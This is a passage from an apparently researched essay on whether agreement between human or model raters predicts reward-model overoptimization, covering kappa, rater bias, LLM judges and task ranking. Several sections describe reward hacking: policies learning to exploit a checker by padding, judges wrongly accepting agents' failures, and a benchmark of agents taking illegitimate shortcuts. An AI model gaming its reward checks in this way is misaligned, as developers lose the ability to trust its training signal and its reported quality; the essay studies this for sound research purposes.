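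| Strength of the relationship (Cramér's phi) | Kappa below which measured accuracy was too high |
|---|---|
| Very strong (0.45) | About 0.55 |
| Moderate to strong (0.20–0.32) | Within the range that the field tolerated |
| Weak (0.06) | Could be above 0.8 |

The simulation shows that the same kappa can occur with either harmless or misleading data, which is a problem for any forecast based on kappa alone. It does not measure overoptimization, because nothing in it optimized against the network.

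The contrast is easy to reproduce for preference labels. Suppose one group of raters makes independent random mistakes on 35% of comparisons. A second group is biased towards longer responses. In the quarter of comparisons where the worse response is longer, each of these raters errs 60% of the time, and in the rest each errs 5% of the time.

| | Random mistakes | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
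| Agreement between two raters | 54.5% | 80.9% |
| Wrong labels, one rater | 35% | 18.75% |
| Wrong labels, majority of 101 raters | About 0.1% | About 24% |

With one rater per comparison, the more consistent group gives better labels. With a majority vote of 101 raters, the random mistakes nearly disappear, but the biased labels get worse because the majority picks the longer response. A developer would rarely pay for 101 labels on one comparison, but labelling more comparisons has a similar effect. At a 35% flip rate, about 11 noisy labels are worth one clean label if the flips are random. So high agreement isn't necessary if the disagreement is random and the budget covers the extra labels.

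Finding out whether there is a pattern is harder. Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether the two coders' labels are associated. An association indicates a pattern, but its absence doesn't rule one out. The test doesn't work for pairwise preferences without ties. With only two possible labels, raters who disagree always give opposite ones, so the association is perfect whatever the cause. A developer would instead have to test whether disagreements, or a rater's choices, are related to features of the responses such as length or formatting.

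### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory distinguishes a procedure's reliability, or how consistently it gives the same result, from its validity, or how well it measures what it is supposed to. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability. In *Evaluating Discourse and Dialogue Coding Schemes*, Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) blame much of the confusion about agreement statistics on people not understanding what it means to assess reliability. One of their examples is a coding manual that describes kappa as a way to "assess labelling accuracy".

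A little algebra shows how far reliability can stand in for validity. Write a rater's verdict on an item as V = T + E, where T is the average verdict that all possible raters would give and E is the individual rater's deviation from it. If deviations are independent between raters and unrelated to the truth, the correlation between two raters is

ρ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

and the correlation between one rater and the truth is

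√ρ × (correlation between T and the truth)

Low reliability therefore limits validity, which cannot exceed √ρ. High reliability only raises the limit.

In the programming study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, the correlation of 0.63 between raters would allow a correlation of up to 0.79 between a rater's verdicts and the truth. The observed correlation with the truth was 0.49. Dividing 0.49 by 0.79 gives a correlation of 0.62 between T and the truth, which is the most that averaging the verdicts of any number of similar raters could have achieved.

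Language models acting as judges can show an even wider gap. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge gave the same verdict on repeated assessments 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. The benchmark's scoring may also contain mistakes, but they would have to be very common to account for a gap this large.

Agreement between two different judges is somewhat better evidence, since they are less likely to share every quirk. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take illegitimate shortcuts, used judges from two companies, which agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.872. A person also reviewed 23 of the cases where the judges agreed, and reached the same verdict in 18 (78%). The human checks were deliberately concentrated on difficult cases, so that figure probably understates the judges' overall accuracy. It may be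 more relevant to training than the overall accuracy, though, if optimization pushes a policy towards cases that are hard to judge.

### Ranking tasks by agreement

The most persuasive defence of agreement is that it could be a useful predictor without being a sufficient one. A developer choosing between tasks may only need a rough ranking. Agreement could provide one if tasks with higher agreement fail less often on average, even if it doesn't measure capacity, coverage or shared errors.

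It is reasonable to hypothesize that rater agreement is enough to predict training failure, but experiments that flip labels cannot confirm this, because they vary agreement within a task. Differences in agreement between tasks have other causes. Raters may agree more on one task because its answers are easier to check, or because a superficial feature makes one response look better to everyone. The first kind of task should be safer to optimize, and the second more dangerous.

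A direct test would measure agreement on many tasks, train a policy on each with the same budget, and compare the ranking of tasks by agreement with their ranking by training failure. If the true correlation between agreement and failure had a magnitude of 0.5, about 29 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Such a study would be expensive but possible with small models.

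The ranking would also depend on how the developer measures agreement. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), annotators judged the outcomes of 106 web tasks, first without seeing an automatic checker's verdict and then with it. Seeing the verdict raised raw agreement with the checker from 79.6% to 82.5% but lowered kappa from 0.57 to 0.53. The two kappas imply that chance agreement rose from about 53% to 63%, which happens when one verdict becomes more common. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) reports 94% agreement between people and an automatic evaluator across all its sampled tasks, with a kappa of 0.84. For the Chrome tasks, however, both sides judged every attempt a failure, so chance agreement was 100% and kappa is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

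Several recent proposals rate tasks by something close to agreement, though their claims are different from the one at issue here. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- everyone agrees what good solutions are;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- it is possible to check many solutions at once;
- the check is closely correlated with quality;
- it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

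The list treats agreement and correlation with quality as separate requirements, much like reliability and validity. Wei predicts that AI will solve tasks with these properties, not that agreement protects against overoptimization. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), also calls verifiability the most predictive feature of what neural networks can learn to do well. His conditions are that a system can restart the task, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward, and they do not include agreement between people.

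Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, comes closer to a numerical rating. For a task with input X and output Y, the reliability ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about the output that the input resolves:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the output, and I(X; Y) is the information that the input provides about it. The remainder, 1 − R*, consists of uncertainty that more context could remove and subjective uncertainty. Formal proofs have neither kind, medical diagnosis has mainly the removable kind, and creative writing has the subjective kind. Majumdar proves that no model of any size can exceed the ceiling, R*.

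The formula also applies to labelling, with the prompt and the two responses as input and the preference as output. If both labels are equally common and 10% are random errors, two raters agree 82% of the time and R* is 0.53. With the noise-free labels of the 2022 experiment, R* is 1, so the labelling task falls in Majumdar's most favourable category, "fully verifiable". A proxy could in principle score perfectly on this task, but a particular proxy may still be far from doing so.

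Majumdar's theory allows for this shortfall. The expected loss of a language model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, is roughly

max(A/N^α, B/D^β) + H(Y|X)

where A and B are constants. The last term is the uncertainty that remains given the input. The exponents α and β depend on the statistical structure of the training tasks, so they can differ between two sets of tasks with the same remaining uncertainty. If β is 0.5, for example, a hundredfold increase in data cuts the data term by 90%, whereas if β is 0.1 it cuts it by only 37%. The law describes the training of language models and rests on assumptions about that structure, so applying it to reward models is speculative. Still, it is a reason to doubt that even a perfect measure of label uncertainty would rank tasks correctly at a fixed budget.

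*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, forecasts hacking risk by domain by rating the gap between what a check rewards and what the developer wants. The gap is low for mathematics with exact answers, medium for search questions scored by word overlap, and high for rewards based on a search agent's cost or use of sources. All these checks are programs that give the same output the same score every time, so repeatability cannot explain the different ratings. Similarly, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a "reliability cliff" where rewards stop being mechanically checkable, but it measures a fall in agreement with the correct answer, not agreement between raters.

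### Agreement on which responses?

Developers usually measure rater agreement on responses that exist before training, but optimization changes the responses the policy produces. Suppose two raters agree on 95% of ordinary comparisons but only 60% of those involving a certain confusing style. If that style appears in 1% of comparisons at the start, overall agreement is 94.7%. If the policy learns to use the style more and it appears in 80% of comparisons, agreement falls to 67%, although neither the raters nor the task has changed.

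Agreement can also fall harmlessly, because a policy's responses may become more alike in quality as it improves. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two independent raters agree 79% of the time when two responses' rewards differ by 2, and 53% when they differ by 0.5. If the policy finds a mistake that nobody notices, agreement may rise while the true reward falls. A change in agreement during training is therefore a reason to inspect the responses, but it does not by itself show whether they are getting worse.

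There is some direct evidence that a judge's reliability depends on whose work it judges. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) analyses 1,106 expert-labelled attempts by four web agents at 300 tasks. One judge based on GPT-4o wrongly accepted 4.7% of one agent's failures and 17.9% of another's. Across 14 judges, wrong acceptances were about twice as common on tasks that at least one other agent had solved (23 to 26%) as on tasks that no other agent had solved (12.4%). The study compares different agents rather than one policy before and after training, but a developer who had measured the judge on the first agent would have badly underestimated its errors on the second.

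None of those agents was searching for the judge's weaknesses. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour, found that every agreement rate it collected came from candidates that were not adversarial. Training against a checker changes this, because the policy gets more reward whenever it finds a response the checker overrates.

Measuring agreement throughout training would keep the figure current. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) do something similar with several language-model judges, excluding a response from the update when the judges disagree strongly about it and otherwise giving more weight to confident judges. Policies trained this way did better on two benchmarks than policies trained with any single judge, whereas simple averaging of the judges' scores did not beat the best single judge. Agreement is therefore useful for filtering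 individual responses, but it offers no protection when all the judges approve the same mistake.

### The inputs a forecast needs

Arunkumar and colleagues tried to predict the type of failure before training from each checker's selection error, whether it tended to score too high or too low, and how often its reward reached the maximum in a short pilot run. These measurements predicted the type of failure much better than its size. Selection error alone would not have been enough. The checker that looked only at the decision had the highest selection error in their table, yet the policy lost less true reward with it than with the checker it learned to exploit by padding. With the decision-only checker, 137 of the 150 training steps provided no learning signal because every response earned full marks.

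A learned reward model adds further sources of error. A quantity should be in the smallest useful set of inputs only if it can change the outcome while the others stay the same. Five quantities appear to meet this condition.

| Input | Cases that differ mainly in this input |
|---|---|
| Match between the labels and the true goal | Raters whose ideal length is the true optimum of 400 words, or 600 words |
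| Effective number of comparisons | 2,000 or 8,000 noise-free comparisons |
| Capacity of the proxy | Small or large proxies trained on the same 90,000 comparisons |
| Coverage | Training on the policy's own responses or on other models' responses |
| Method and amount of optimization | Best-of-n with the same proxy at n = 10 or n = 60,000 |

The labels may express the wrong goal, and the proxy may have too little data or capacity to learn what they express. Coverage indicates whether what the proxy has learned applies to the responses the policy will produce. The amount of optimization determines how much the remaining errors matter, and a figure for that amount means little unless the optimization method is also given.

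Held-out accuracy could replace the number of comparisons and capacity if it reliably summarized what the proxy had learned, but the evidence for that is mixed. Even with all five inputs, the prediction would be somewhat uncertain, because the random seed also affects the outcome.

A forecast can use agreement to estimate the effective number of comparisons, because kappa is roughly the share of labels that remains useful if raters err independently and at random. Multiplying the number of labels by kappa underestimates the effective number if raters disagree mainly about close comparisons. It overestimates the number if raters share a bias, because the bias can raise kappa while making the labels a worse match for the goal. A developer who uses agreement in a forecast therefore also has to find out why raters disagree, and check a sample of the comparisons they agree on against a better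 standard.
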